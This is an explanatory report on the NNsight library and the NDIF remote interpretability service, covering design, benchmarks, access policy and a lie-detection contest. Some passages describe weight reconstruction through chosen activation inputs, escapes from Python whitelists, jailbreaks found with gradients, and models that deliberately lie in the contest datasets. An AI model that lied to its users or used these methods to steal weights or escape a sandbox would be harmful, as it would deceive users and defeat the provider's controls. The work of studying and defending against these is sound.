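In a similar example, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues set three neurons in an MLP layer of Llama-3.1-8B to 10 while the model processed "The truth is the", which made it produce "lie" instead of "truth". The intervention takes three lines of code in NNsight and six with ordinary hooks.

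### The intervention graph

In the paper's design, the indented lines built a plan of calculations to run later. Reading `layer.output` returned a placeholder, and every operation on a placeholder added a step to the plan, which Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues call the **intervention graph**. When the block ended, NNsight could run the graph locally or send it to a server.

They start from the model's own calculation, which they also write as a graph, *C* = (*V*, *A*, *E*). *V* is the set of values, such as hidden states, and *A* is the set of operations, such as layers. The arrows *E* run from a value to an operation that uses it, or from an operation to the value it produces. An intervention has a small graph of its own, *C*′ = (*V*′, *A*′, *E*′), and two kinds of arrow connect it to the model:

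- A **getter** brings one of the model's values into an operation of the intervention, so the getters are a subset of *V* × *A*′.
- A **setter** brings a value from the intervention into one of the model's operations, so the setters are a subset of *V*′ × *A*.

Suppose a researcher wants to halve the hidden states after layer 10. A getter leads from the output of layer 10 to the operation "multiply by 0.5", and a setter leads from the product to layer 11, which then uses the halved values. A researcher who only wants to read a value needs a getter but no setter.

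The combined graph must not contain a cycle, or the server could never finish the calculation. If an edit reads a value *v* and changes the input of an operation *a*, the model must have no path from *a* back to *v*. For example, an edit can't use the output of layer 20 to change layer 10, because layer 20's output depends on layer 10. There must also be no path from the edit's result back to the operation that receives *v*.

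A researcher can get around this restriction by running the model twice, reading layer 20 in the first run and using the value at layer 10 in the second. NNsight can group these runs in a *session* and send them as a single request, so the value from the first run stays on the server instead of being downloaded and sent back. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues also give sample code that uses a session to train a low-rank adaptor for Llama-3.1-70B remotely. The server creates and trains the adaptor's matrices and returns only their final values.

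The graph covered all 217 of PyTorch's basic operations on arrays of numbers, as well as gradients and changes to weights. NNsight stored it as a JSON text file, so a researcher could archive an experiment, or another laboratory could run exactly the same one. The library could also check the shapes of the arrays to catch some mistakes before the request reached the server.

Knowing the whole graph before starting also let NNsight limit memory use. A large model produces far more activations than anyone wants to keep, so NNsight counted how many later steps still needed each value and deleted the value when the count reached zero. Calling `save()` added a step that never finished with the value, so NNsight kept it until the end.

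### From a laptop to a divided model

NDIF keeps each model on its own group of GPUs. For a very large model, it uses tensor parallelism, which gives each GPU a slice of every large weight matrix. A GPU's slice and the activations it computes are called a *shard*. A request went through the paper's system as follows:

1. NNsight sends the graph to NDIF's front-end server, which puts it in a queue.
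2. A router passes it to the lead shard of the requested model.
3. The lead shard sends a copy of the whole graph to every other shard, and all of them wait until they have it.
4. The shards run the model together. When the graph needs an activation that is spread over several GPUs, the system assembles the full version, carries out the researcher's steps on it and divides the result again.
5. The lead shard collects the saved values and puts them in storage on the front-end server.
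6. The server notifies the researcher's computer, which downloads the values and assigns them to the variables in the original program.

The fourth step spares researchers the most work. Without it, anyone who wanted to change a hidden state would have to find out which part of the vector each GPU held. It adds some time, because the GPUs have to exchange their parts at each intervention.

### Sharing one copy safely

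When several users run experiments on one loaded copy of a model, an arrangement called **co-tenancy**, each user must get the same result they would get from a private copy. This is difficult in interpretability research because every user wants to change the model. If one user ablates a unit and the change persists, the next user's results will be wrong, probably without any visible sign.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe several protections for shared models. The intervention graph changes the activations of one run, and NNsight removes its hooks from the model afterwards. Users can work only with a copy of the shared parameters, so an edit like ROME would leave the original weights intact. To submit a request, a user has to download the empty version of the model from Hugging Face, where the model's provider controls access, so someone without permission to use Llama, for instance,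 can't get around the licence through NDIF.

The system also ran only one request at a time on each copy of a model. Keeping the weights loaded between requests still saves a great deal, but users have to wait for each other. In a load test, the team simulated between 1 and 100 simultaneous users of Llama-3.1-8B on one 48-gigabyte GPU. Each user requested the output of a random layer on a prompt of up to 24 tokens. The median response time rose roughly in proportion to the number of users, and response times became less predictable.

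The team planned to put several users' prompts into the same run, which would make better use of the GPUs. A model can process many prompts together as rows of one array, so the system would have to apply each user's changes only to that user's rows. A mistake in tracking the rows could let one experiment affect another.

Two earlier systems handled sharing differently. Garçon, an internal tool at Anthropic, lets researchers run any code inside a model on a remote cluster. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues argue that this makes sharing unsafe, so every Garçon user needs a separate copy of the model. Petals, a public project, spreads a model's layers across volunteers' computers. Researchers run their own code on their own machines, which makes sharing safe, but every intervention requires sending hidden states to the researcher's machine and back.

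The intervention graph was meant to avoid both problems. A graph is a list of known operations, so a server can run it next to the model without giving users free control of the machine. Commercial-scale programs for serving models, such as vLLM, also let many users share one copy of a model, but they normally return only its output.

### From graphs to threads

The graph kept researchers from using a trace's values in ordinary Python conditions, because those values didn't exist yet when Python read the code. An instruction such as "if this activation is above 5, set it to zero" needs a number to compare with 5, but the trace had only a placeholder at that point.

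NNsight no longer works this way. By version 0.6.2, from spring 2026, NDIF's *nnsight* page described a design based on *threads*, which are parts of a program that can take turns running:

1. When Python reaches the `with` block, NNsight captures the code inside it and moves on without running it.
2. It then starts the model and runs the captured code in a separate worker thread.
3. When the code asks for a layer's output, the worker waits until the model has finished that layer.
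4. A hook gives the worker the real value. The model now waits while the worker reads or changes it.
5. The model continues when the worker asks for another value or reaches the end of the code.

In the example trace, the worker waits at the first indented line until GPT-2 XL has finished the layer. It then copies the hidden state, sets the original to zero and requests the model's final output. The model continues to the next layer, with the zeros in place, only after that request.

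Researchers can now use ordinary `if` statements and loops, because every value is a real array by the time their code uses it. To compare prompts, they can open a separate block for each one within the same trace. Each block has its own worker, which handles only that prompt's rows, and the workers run one at a time. Researchers can also use a value from one block in another, which is a convenient way to write activation patching.

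The new design requires researchers to request values in the order in which the model computes them. If the code requests layer 5 and then layer 2, NNsight reports an error because the model has already passed layer 2. Researchers have to request gradients in the opposite order, because PyTorch computes them from the last layer to the first. The graph was more flexible about order, since NNsight sorted its steps by the part of the model they belonged to.

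If a researcher loops over all the tokens a model generates without specifying how many, the worker waits after the last token for another one that never comes. The code after the loop never runs, and NNsight issues only a warning. Setting a limit is still recommended in version 0.8.4.

The change probably came with version 0.5. NDIF's *NNsight AI Agent Guide*, written for coding assistants, lists ordinary `if` statements as a feature of version 0.5 and later. It also says that NNsight keeps an older way of saving values so that code written for version 0.4 still works. According to NDIF's *Releases* (2026), version 0.5.6 came out on 29 September 2025, so the new design was very likely in use by then. By December, the library had a setting for storing a trace's source code to speed up repeated runs, which fits a design that captures code. NNsight therefore seems to have dropped the graph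 in 2025, the year *NNsight and NDIF* appeared at ICLR, a machine learning conference.

### Running other people's Python

The change weakens one of the paper's arguments for safe sharing. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues had contrasted the graph's fixed operations with the arbitrary code that Garçon accepts, but a system that captures a researcher's Python and runs it beside the model is much closer to Garçon. Besides changing activations, that code could, for example, try to read files on the server or contact other computers.

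NDIF restricts remote code to an approved list of Python modules, which are packages of functions that a program can import. Its technical documentation included this whitelist by January 2026. Such a list could permit PyTorch, for instance, while excluding the modules that manage files and network connections.

A whitelist is weaker protection than a graph of known operations. Python has many indirect ways to reach functions, so code can sometimes reach a forbidden one through an object it is allowed to use. Services that run strangers' code usually add other barriers, such as a separate container for each job with no access to the rest of the machine. The safety of sharing a model now probably depends more on these barriers than on the form in which users submit experiments.

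Some of the original protections didn't rely on the graph. In both designs, the provider controls who may download a model, and hooks are removed after each run. Co-tenancy can also tolerate some malicious users if the service knows who they are, and NDIF requires a personal key. But the 2024 paper's claim that the request format itself makes sharing safe is no longer true of the software.

### The cost of a remote run

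Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues first checked that NNsight wasn't slow on a researcher's own hardware. They compared it with three other libraries for changing activations. Baukit is an earlier library by Bau, pyvene offers ready-made kinds of intervention for PyTorch models, and TransformerLens gives language models of different designs a common format. They used a machine with four H100 GPUs and patched activations on 32 examples of the task with John and Mary, in which a model has to name who received an object. The times are in seconds:

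| Library | Loading GPT-2 XL | Loading Llama-3.1-8B | Patching GPT-2 XL | Patching Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| baukit | 3.1 | 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| pyvene | 3.1 | 5.7 | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| TransformerLens | 9.0 | 20.6 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| NNsight | 3.5 | 6.0 | 0.07 | 0.34 |

The results were much the same on Gemma-7B, which has 8.5 billion parameters despite its name. TransformerLens took about three times as long as the others to load a model, probably because it converts the weights to its own format. It was also slow at patching GPT-2 XL, but not the larger models. For someone with their own GPUs, features therefore matter more than speed when choosing between these libraries. For instance, TransformerLens works only with transformer language models, while NNsight accepts any PyTorch network.

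The team then compared a private allocation on a computing cluster, where the researcher has to load the model, with NDIF, where it is already loaded. They used the same hardware for both and tested eight sizes of OPT, a family of language models from Meta. These are the average times for five of the sizes, again in seconds:

| Parameters | Cluster, set-up | Cluster, patching | NDIF, set-up | NDIF, patching |
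|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.64 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.54 |
| 1.3 billion | 1.24 | 0.07 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| 2.7 billion | 1.87 | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| 13 billion | 5.97 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.77 |
| 66 billion | 23.70 | 1.89 | 0.42 | 2.74 |

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues conclude that remote execution saves time for models with about 3 billion parameters or more. If we add the set-up and patching times, NDIF is slightly slower for the smallest model and slightly faster at 1.3 billion parameters. It takes less than half as long at 2.7 billion and about an eighth as long at 66 billion.

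NDIF saves time only because users don't have to load the model. Patching by itself was slower on NDIF at every model size because the request and results have to cross a network, which added 0.3 to 0.6 seconds for most sizes and 0.85 seconds for the largest.

How much time a researcher saves therefore depends on how many experiments they run before giving up their allocation. With the 66-billion-parameter model, NDIF starts about 23.3 seconds ahead and loses 0.85 seconds on each batch. After *n* batches, the two take the same time when

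23.70 + 1.89*n* = 0.42 + 2.74*n*

which gives *n* ≈ 27. From the 28th batch on, the private allocation is faster. For Llama-3.1-70B, which took 43.6 seconds to load on the cluster and 0.7 on NDIF, the same calculation gives about 114 batches. A thorough search over every token and layer can easily need more runs than that. On a busy day, NDIF would also add time in the queue.

The comparison applies only to researchers who have a suitable cluster. Those without one can still run an experiment remotely on a 70-billion-parameter model in a few seconds, which is fast enough to try an idea, look at the result and change the experiment.

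### Moving hidden states or moving code

The last comparison in the paper was between NDIF and Petals. To make it fair, the team installed both systems privately on a server with one GPU and connected to it over a network that carried about 60 megabytes per second. The two took about the same time to run a model without interventions, but NDIF was much faster when the team patched activations.

The difference comes from what each system sends. To patch an activation in Petals, the researcher's computer receives the hidden states at one layer, changes them and sends them back before the next layer can run. NDIF changes the hidden states on the server and can also calculate the final measure there, so it needs to return only a few numbers.

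As an illustration, suppose a researcher patches 32 prompts of 20 tokens in a model whose hidden states have 8,192 entries of two bytes each. The hidden states at one layer take up

32 × 20 × 8,192 × 2 ≈ 10.5 million bytes

At 60 megabytes per second, transferring one layer's activations for 32 prompts takes about 0.17 seconds in each direction. If the researcher repeats the experiment for each of 80 layers, the transfers alone take about 28 seconds. The logit differences for the same prompts would take up a few hundred bytes.

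The result supports NDIF's central idea that sending an experiment's code is more efficient than sending the activations it works on, because the code is much smaller. It is weak evidence about the quality of Petals as a whole, because Petals' developers mainly intended it for running models, not for changing them.

### A faster engine with fewer interventions

Since 2024, the main competition has come from vLLM, a widely used program that produces text much faster than the standard Hugging Face software, largely because it continuously regroups requests to keep the GPUs busy. NNsight has a version for vLLM, which the group rebuilt in December 2025 to work with models split across several GPUs. The same release made interventions faster in general and let users gain more speed by giving up conveniences such as sharing variables between prompts.

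In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, released an alternative called vLLM-Lens. Its developers wanted to study models with up to a trillion parameters and found the existing tools too slow or unable to run them. In their main speed test, OPT-30B wrote 1,000 replies to prompts from a public dataset on a single GPU, and each tool had to record the hidden states of all tokens at one layer. They report how many times faster vLLM-Lens was:

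| Compared with | vLLM-Lens was faster by a factor of |
|---|---|
| Hugging Face software with hooks | 8.1 |
| NNsight 0.6.3, vLLM version | 10.6 |
| TransformerLens | 44.8 |

Recording the hidden states made vLLM-Lens only about 20% slower than vLLM alone. Surprisingly, NNsight did worse than ordinary hooks, even though it was using vLLM, the faster engine. vLLM-Lens's developers traced most of the problem to specific faults that the Northeastern group was already fixing. These faults also forced them to give NNsight the prompts in smaller batches to avoid running out of memory.

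In their test, the version of NNsight then in preparation was as fast as vLLM-Lens on one GPU but took 1.9 times as long when the model was divided among four. They call this test provisional, but it suggests that most of the tenfold gap came from the faults, not from the flexibility of NNsight's design.

The developers also note that they ran all the tests on a cluster for which they had optimised vLLM-Lens, so the results may favour it. But they used the same operation on every prompt, and they expect vLLM-Lens to do even better when prompts need different operations. They didn't test NNsight's remote execution, so the figures don't measure how fast an experiment on NDIF would be.

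For the largest models, the comparison includes times only for vLLM-Lens, because NNsight ran out of memory on several machines even with small models. Running three lie-detection probes on 371 conversations with Kimi-K2.5, which has a trillion parameters, took just under four and a half minutes on 16 GPUs.

vLLM-Lens achieves this by supporting far fewer interventions. A researcher can read hidden states or add a vector to them, which is enough to apply a probe or a function vector. It doesn't by itself cover the outputs of single attention heads, so the searches that found function-vector heads and filter heads would need extra code. Its developers recommend NNsight or TransformerLens for work that needs more than hidden states.

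Prompts from different users or experiments are also easier to combine in a single run when requests can use only a few operations than when each can contain a different Python program. vLLM-Lens records which tokens belong to which request and applies each operation only to that request's tokens. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues had planned similar shared runs for NDIF.

The tenfold gap applies to an old version of NNsight. The library had reached version 0.8.4 by November 2026, and still supports vLLM alongside the standard Hugging Face software. The provisional test gives good reason to expect that the speed difference on one GPU is no longer large in current versions. It is less clear whether later releases have also caught up on models split across many GPUs, where a faster engine would help most.

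## Outside access to model internals and NDIF's record

NDIF lets people read and change a model's hidden states without holding its weights. This is a form of **structured access**, a term Shevlane (2022) used in *Structured Access* for any controlled, arm's-length interaction between an AI system and its users. Anyone who has the weights can copy the model, retrain it and pass it on, whereas someone who reaches it through an interface can only use it. The provider can monitor that use, refuse some requests or withdraw access.

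Shevlane doubts that developers can achieve the same control by publishing only part of a model. Microsoft researchers tried this with DialoGPT, a chatbot that often produced offensive replies. They released the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users couldn't get any text out of it unless they found substitute code online, which gave them the whole chatbot.

His main example of structured access was OpenAI's GPT-3, which approved users could reach only through a web page or a programming interface. He also suggested that developers could let academics run interpretability tests remotely on a private model. In discussions of NDIF, "structured access" usually has this narrower meaning, in which outsiders inspect or alter a model's computation without receiving the weights.

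*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) calls the most generous version "de facto white-box" access. Outsiders can run any calculation on the model but can't copy its parameters. The table compares it with the two extremes.

| What an outsider can do | Text-only interface | De facto white-box access | Full download |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask test questions and write attacks by hand | Yes | Yes | Yes |
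| Use gradients to search for prompts that cause failures | No | Yes | Yes |
| Read and change activations | No | Yes | Yes |
| Train the model further | No | Yes | Yes |
| Copy the weights | No | No | Yes |

NDIF aims to provide the access described in the middle column, but every model it hosts can also be downloaded. The last row makes little difference to its current users, who benefit mainly because someone else runs the model. That row would matter if a company offered a closed model through the same interface.

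### Large models and the survey of 184 papers

The group's case for NDIF has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some important behaviour appears only in large models.
2. Outside researchers need a model's internals to study that behaviour.
3. Few of them can host such a model.
4. So they need a shared service that hosts large models and exposes their internals.

Some of the evidence for the first premise comes from interviews with 12 AI researchers in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023). Seven mentioned abilities that large models have and small ones lack. One gave the example of telling a model to replace certain words with *x* and *y*. GPT-4 did this easily, but the open models with about 20 billion parameters struggled, and the researcher wondered whether it was worth studying the mechanism in a model that couldn't do the task.

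Some of these abilities may appear less suddenly than people thought. Casper and colleagues cite work by Schaeffer and others showing that the choice of test can misrepresent how abilities emerge. But even if an ability improves gradually with size, a model that rarely succeeds is poorly suited to studying its mechanism.

A better objection is that small models keep improving. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues mention two studies that used Yi-34B and Qwen 2 72B, and reply that these models still perform worse than Llama 3.1 405B. Yet in the group's study of beliefs, a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters went through the same steps as the 405-billion-parameter Llama. At two bytes per parameter, the smaller model takes up 28 gigabytes and fits on a single GPU. Researchers may therefore need a large model only temporarily to study any one behaviour, but those who wait for small models to catch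 up will always study new abilities late.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues used 184 papers from an existing review of interpretability to show that research was lagging behind. For each paper, they recorded the largest open-weight model it studied and that model's score on the MMLU test, where guessing scores 25%. They had to estimate some of the scores. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% studied only models that scored below 40%, even though much better open-weight models had come out.

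The survey shows a gap but not its cause. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues attribute it partly to an earlier shortage of capable models and partly to engineering barriers. Researchers also have good reasons to choose a small model, since experiments run faster and the results are easier to compare with earlier work, much of which used GPT-2.

The interviews are better evidence about causes, because Bucknall and Trager asked researchers directly. Seven, all based mainly in universities, said that lack of access to suitable models could determine whether they pursued a project. The sample is small, and some of the seven wanted to fine-tune a model rather than look inside it.

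### What outsiders need to see

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, which Bau co-wrote, makes the fullest case for the second premise. Someone who can only send prompts can discover that a model fails, but no finite number of prompts can rule out further failures. Gradients make the search for failures much more efficient because they indicate which changes to a prompt would bring the model closer to failing. Researchers developed some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using this method on open models, then found that the same prompts worked on the closed ones. Training a model further can also bring out harmful abilities that its developer has suppressed.

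Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor checking for sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The auditor wants to know whether the model adapts its answers to a user's politics. An auditor who sees only text can only try many conversations, but one with access to the internals can train a classifier to tell from the hidden states whether the user is liberal or conservative. If the classifier fails, the model probably isn't using that information.

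The inference is weaker than it looks because a classifier can miss information that is present, as can the linear probes in the group's erasure tests. A failed classifier still provides some evidence that conversations alone can't.

Published interpretability research depends heavily on this access. Bucknall and Trager examined 66 papers on AI safety, including 25 on interpretability. Of the interpretability papers, 14 studied models belonging to the researchers or their employers, 9 used open models, 2 combined several kinds of access, and none relied only on a programming interface. University researchers were at a disadvantage, as only one of their 18 papers used an internal model, compared with 26 of the 37 papers from companies.

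Other kinds of research need less access. Five of the 15 papers on evaluating models used only a programming interface, and Bucknall and Trager concluded that sending prompts was enough for many current evaluations. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access should be the minimum for an audit, because the results are faithful to how the system behaves in practice and the risks are lower than with deeper access. The second premise is therefore nearly self-evident for questions about mechanisms, but open to dispute when an auditor only wants to know whether a model does something harmful.

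### The cost of hosting

The third premise has the strongest support. According to Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, a lab with high-end GPUs can study models of up to about 70 billion parameters. A 530-billion-parameter model needs about a terabyte of GPU memory spread over several machines. Bau's (2024) memo on the project's aims, *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight*, puts the practical limit for most academics at about 100 billion parameters.

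The conclusion also holds only if sharing a loaded model is better than giving each researcher time on a supercomputer. NDIF's *The Fabric* points out that supercomputers allocate time in large blocks, while an experiment on a loaded model may take a fraction of a second. The timings in the previous section showed that a private allocation becomes faster once a researcher has enough batches to run. The argument is therefore strongest for short experiments and for people without access to a cluster.

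### The NSF award and the machines

In May 2024 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) announced a $9 million grant to Northeastern for NDIF. NSF said the service would give US researchers a view of large models' internal computations that academia then lacked. The award also pays for software and a training programme with a network of 63 universities and colleges.

The award runs from 1 May 2024 to 30 April 2028, according to HigherGov's public grant record, *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models*. By August 2025, NSF had committed $6.19 million, up from $1.61 million at the start. It will probably commit the rest in later instalments, since it had already increased the total in stages.

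That record lists no funding after April 2028. In March 2025, the group asked for sustained federal support in a paper on US AI policy discussed below. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* (2026) describes plans to turn a pilot programme that gives researchers computing resources into a permanent national service. NDIF uses those resources, so a permanent service could help with its computing, but the plans don't include a commitment to pay for NDIF's engineers.

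NDIF's machines are at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) in Illinois. The original plan relied on DeltaAI, a new cluster that was to triple the centre's computing capacity for AI, according to NCSA's *DeltaAI Utilized in Groundbreaking Research Project to Democratize AI*. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues also named DeltaAI as the main hardware. NDIF now says it runs on Delta, an older cluster at the same centre. NSF's 2026 article still mentions DeltaAI, but it also describes NDIF in the future tense, so NDIF's own account is more likely to be current.

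A copy of NDIF's home page, stored on an unrelated website in June 2026, lists one machine with eight H200 GPUs and six machines with four A40s each, for a total of 32 GPUs. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the largest machine has 1,128 gigabytes. That is enough for either Llama 3.1 405B, which needs 810 gigabytes, or DeepSeek R1, whose 671 billion parameters take up 671 gigabytes at one byte each, but not for both at once.

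The home page also labels the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama models "hot" and the two largest models "warm", so users presumably have to wait while NDIF loads a warm model. If these figures are right, NDIF depends mostly on one machine to run the very largest models.

### Models, users and papers

The service tested Llama 3.1 405B in a pilot programme. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues thank the programme's "many early testers". In spring 2026, NDIF's website featured that model alongside the much smaller GPT-J, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B and the image generator FLUX.1-Schnell. Users can also ask the service to load other models, including copies saved during training.

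Access to the NSF-funded machines is free for research and teaching, but users need a US affiliation or a collaborator with one. Anyone in the world can use NNsight on their own hardware. NDIF also offers Workbench, a web application for people who don't want to write code.

The available usage figures come from NDIF itself. In spring 2026, it listed 32 papers on its website under the heading "Research Using NDIF" and asked users to report new ones by email. On another page, it claimed more than 100 universities and laboratories and more than 1,000 research citations. By June, it reported over 110 papers and 1,200 members in its online forum on the home page.

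The number of papers is unlikely to have more than tripled in a few months, so the two totals probably use different criteria. The larger one covers "NDIF and NNsight" and may include work that researchers did with the library on their own machines. None of the figures shows how many people run experiments on NDIF's hardware, or how many papers used a model too large for the researchers to host themselves. The latter would be the best test of the argument for a shared service.

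### Shared models without shared internals

Other public institutions also host large models for scientists. Argonne National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, runs an inference service on its computing clusters. In a webinar, its supercomputing facility, ALCF (2025), showed how to use the service through a chat page or a programming interface. The interface uses the same format as OpenAI's and also accepts large batches of prompts.

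An interface in that format returns text and sometimes the probabilities of the chosen tokens. It has no standard request for reading or changing a hidden state during a run. Argonne's service therefore seems to solve the hosting problem for people who only need a model's answers, but not for those who want to patch an attention head.

Its design could in principle support more. Slides by Argonne National Laboratory (2026) show that requests to one cluster, Sophia, go through Globus Compute, a system for running Python functions on remote machines. NNsight also sends Python to the machine that holds the model. But Argonne uses Globus Compute to load models and direct requests to them, and ALCF describes an architecture that separates users from what runs behind the interface. To offer what NDIF does, Argonne would have to let researchers' code run between a model's layers.

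### A contest to detect lies

In summer 2026 NDIF ran a contest with Cadenza Labs, which studies lie detection, and the funder Schmidt Sciences to test the second premise directly. In their call for datasets, *Red Team*, the organisers asked how much text-only tools would gain from access to a model's internals.

In Cadenza Labs and NDIF's *Aletheia's Quest* (2026), nine teams prepared datasets in which models lied in different ways, and other teams then built lie detectors and competed for $50,000 in prizes. The organisers counted a statement as a lie if the model believed it to be false, and they inferred a model's beliefs from what it consistently said when it had no reason to lie. The contest ran on NDIF through NNsight, so contestants didn't need their own GPUs.

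The best outside account of the contest comes from EleutherAI (2026), a research group that competed in it. Thirty teams signed up and 19 submitted a detector. The suspect models had 27 to 120 billion parameters. In the text-only track, a detector could read the conversation, question the suspect model and consult a smaller trusted model, Qwen 3.5 9B. In the other track, it could also access the suspect model's internals.

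In EleutherAI's text-only method, the trusted model first answered the user's question without seeing the suspect's reply. It then rewrote that reply as a list of factual claims. Finally, it judged twice whether the reply was honest or deceptive, with the order of the two options swapped to cancel out any preference for the first option.

The table gives average AUROC scores on the two validation datasets, Iris and Notus. AUROC is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest answer, so guessing scores 0.5.

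| Detector | Uses internals | Iris | Notus | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers' text-only judge | No | 0.961 | 0.556 | 0.758 |
| Organisers' best internal probe | Yes | 0.746 | 0.543 | 0.644 |
| EleutherAI, text only | No | 0.966 | 0.885 | 0.926 |
| EleutherAI, with internals | Yes | 0.987 | 0.903 | 0.945 |

Access to internals raised EleutherAI's average score by only 0.019, but this still cut the number of wrongly ranked pairs by about a quarter compared with the text-only detector. The gain was larger for yes-or-no decisions, where accuracy rose from 83.2% to 89.0% with lies and honest answers weighted equally. The team SAIN overtook EleutherAI on the last day, scoring about 0.95 with text alone and 0.97 with internals. The final ranking depended on separate, hidden data.

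These results are weak evidence about the value of hidden states. EleutherAI's second detector was mostly the first with two additions. One asked the suspect model whether its reply was honest and measured how much more likely the model was to answer "no" than "yes", which requires output probabilities but not hidden states. The other was a linear probe, which the team used only when the conversation involved tools and contained no claim that the judge could check.

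The team had tried to rely more on probes. But when it later tested five probes across many datasets, each gave reversed results on at least one dataset, rating honest answers as more suspicious than lies. A direction that indicates lying in one setting can mean something else in another.

Most of the lies also concerned ordinary facts that the judge could check, which gave text-only detection an advantage that may not last. To test how much this helped, EleutherAI selected 60 trivia questions that Gemma 3 27B always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong, then paired every question with the same reply, a denial of knowing the answer. The reply itself contained no clue, yet three judge models detected the false denials with scores of 0.66 to 0.76.

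The judges seem to have used their own ability to answer a question as a guide to whether Gemma could answer it. That ability predicted the lies even better, with a score of about 0.82. This method should work less well when the suspect model can answer many questions that the judge can't, or when its answers mislead by leaving something out. Internals might help most then, but the contest's validation data contained few good tests of such cases.

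The contest shows that outside teams could use NDIF's service for a month of demanding work. EleutherAI criticised the easy Iris dataset and the lack of contact between teams, and didn't list the service's reliability among its main complaints. But EleutherAI was one of the most active teams, and 11 of the 30 teams that signed up never submitted anything.

### Bringing closed models into the system

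NDIF's most obvious limitation is that the strongest models are closed. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that companies could offer the same interface to their own models while keeping the weights secret. Two policy papers develop this argument.

In the 2024 memo, Bau presents NDIF as a compromise between closed and open release. Closed models leave knowledge of AI with a few companies, while open models can't be recalled, as Stability AI found after people used its image generator, Stable Diffusion, to make sexual images of children. With structured access, a provider could update or withdraw a model while many outsiders went on studying it. Bau expects this to help with problems nobody has thought to test for. He also wants neutral hosts, because businesses may not want to share their data and methods with a model developer that might compete with them.

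Bau, McGrath and colleagues (2025) wrote the second paper, *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security*, in response to the US government's call for ideas for its AI Action Plan. They argue that the US will lose its lead in AI if its companies keep their models closed. They point out that research on how reasoning models work had concentrated on China's DeepSeek R1 because OpenAI didn't expose the internals of its own models. They propose a standard for "open-inference" AI, in which the weights stay secret but outsiders can inspect and change the model's calculations. They also ask for sustained funding for projects such as NDIF, computing resources reserved for interpretability, and a working group at the US standards agency, NIST.

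The observation about DeepSeek supports their case, since it shows researchers choosing a model because it was open, even though a better one existed. Other claims go well beyond the evidence. The paper states that "with the right tools, no cognitive mystery is beyond reach", but in the group's own experiments, a circuit small enough to label by hand accounted for only about a fifth of a tiny model's behaviour on one kind of sentence. Two of the four authors help run organisations that do interpretability work for clients, so they have an interest in the funding they recommend.

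The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* repeats the idea of a NIST working group but is more cautious about the science, noting that AI companies expect to need five to ten years to understand models' internals reliably.

### Keeping the weights secret

A company that adopted the interface would have to stop users from stealing the weights. Bau proposes limiting how much data can leave the service. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters of two bytes each, or 2,000 gigabytes, and all users together may download 10 gigabytes a day. Stealing the model would use up the whole allowance for 200 days, and the provider would probably notice. One day's allowance would cover about 950 downloads of the size in the earlier patching example, and most experiments need to return far less.

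Blocking requests for the weights themselves doesn't stop users from reconstructing them. If a layer computes *y* = *Wx* and a user can choose *x*, then setting *x* to (1, 0, 0, …) makes *y* equal to the first column of *W*. Moving the 1 along reveals the other columns. Casper and colleagues warn more generally that products of weights and activations allow someone to reconstruct the weights. Copying a whole model this way still requires downloading about as many numbers as it has parameters, so a limit on all downloads would also slow this method. The limit would protect less well against someone who wanted only one layer or a compressed copy.

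NDIF now runs researchers' own Python beside the model, so a company would also have to trust the barriers around that code. Casper and colleagues describe some alternatives. Auditors could develop their tests on a mock version of the model and have the company run them on the real one. They could also work at the company's offices, as international inspectors do at nuclear sites. On-site work gives auditors more freedom with less risk of a leak, but it would be impractical for the hundreds of small experiments that NDIF is meant to support.

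Technical safeguards don't give companies a reason to open their models. Casper and colleagues expect developers to restrict access unless the law requires otherwise. The EU's code of practice for AI developers calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't specify what that includes. RUSI (2026), a British defence and security institute, has examined the risks of giving third parties access to closed models and how to reduce those risks. *Model access for third-parties*, a post on an AI safety forum, warns that the gap between what company employees can use and what outsiders can use may grow.

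### Transparency and misuse

The access that helps an auditor find a weakness can also help an attacker exploit it, as Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues warn in their paper. For the models NDIF hosts now, the added risk is probably small, because anyone with enough hardware can already download them and experiment in private. NDIF, by contrast, requires an account and can monitor what users do. But it does make the largest models easier to attack for people without that hardware.

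The risk would be greater for a closed model, because attackers would gain gradients and activations they can't get elsewhere. A provider could limit the deepest access to researchers it has vetted, as Bucknall and Trager recommend. That would be less open than Bau wants, since he expects unforeseen problems to be found only if many different people can look for them.
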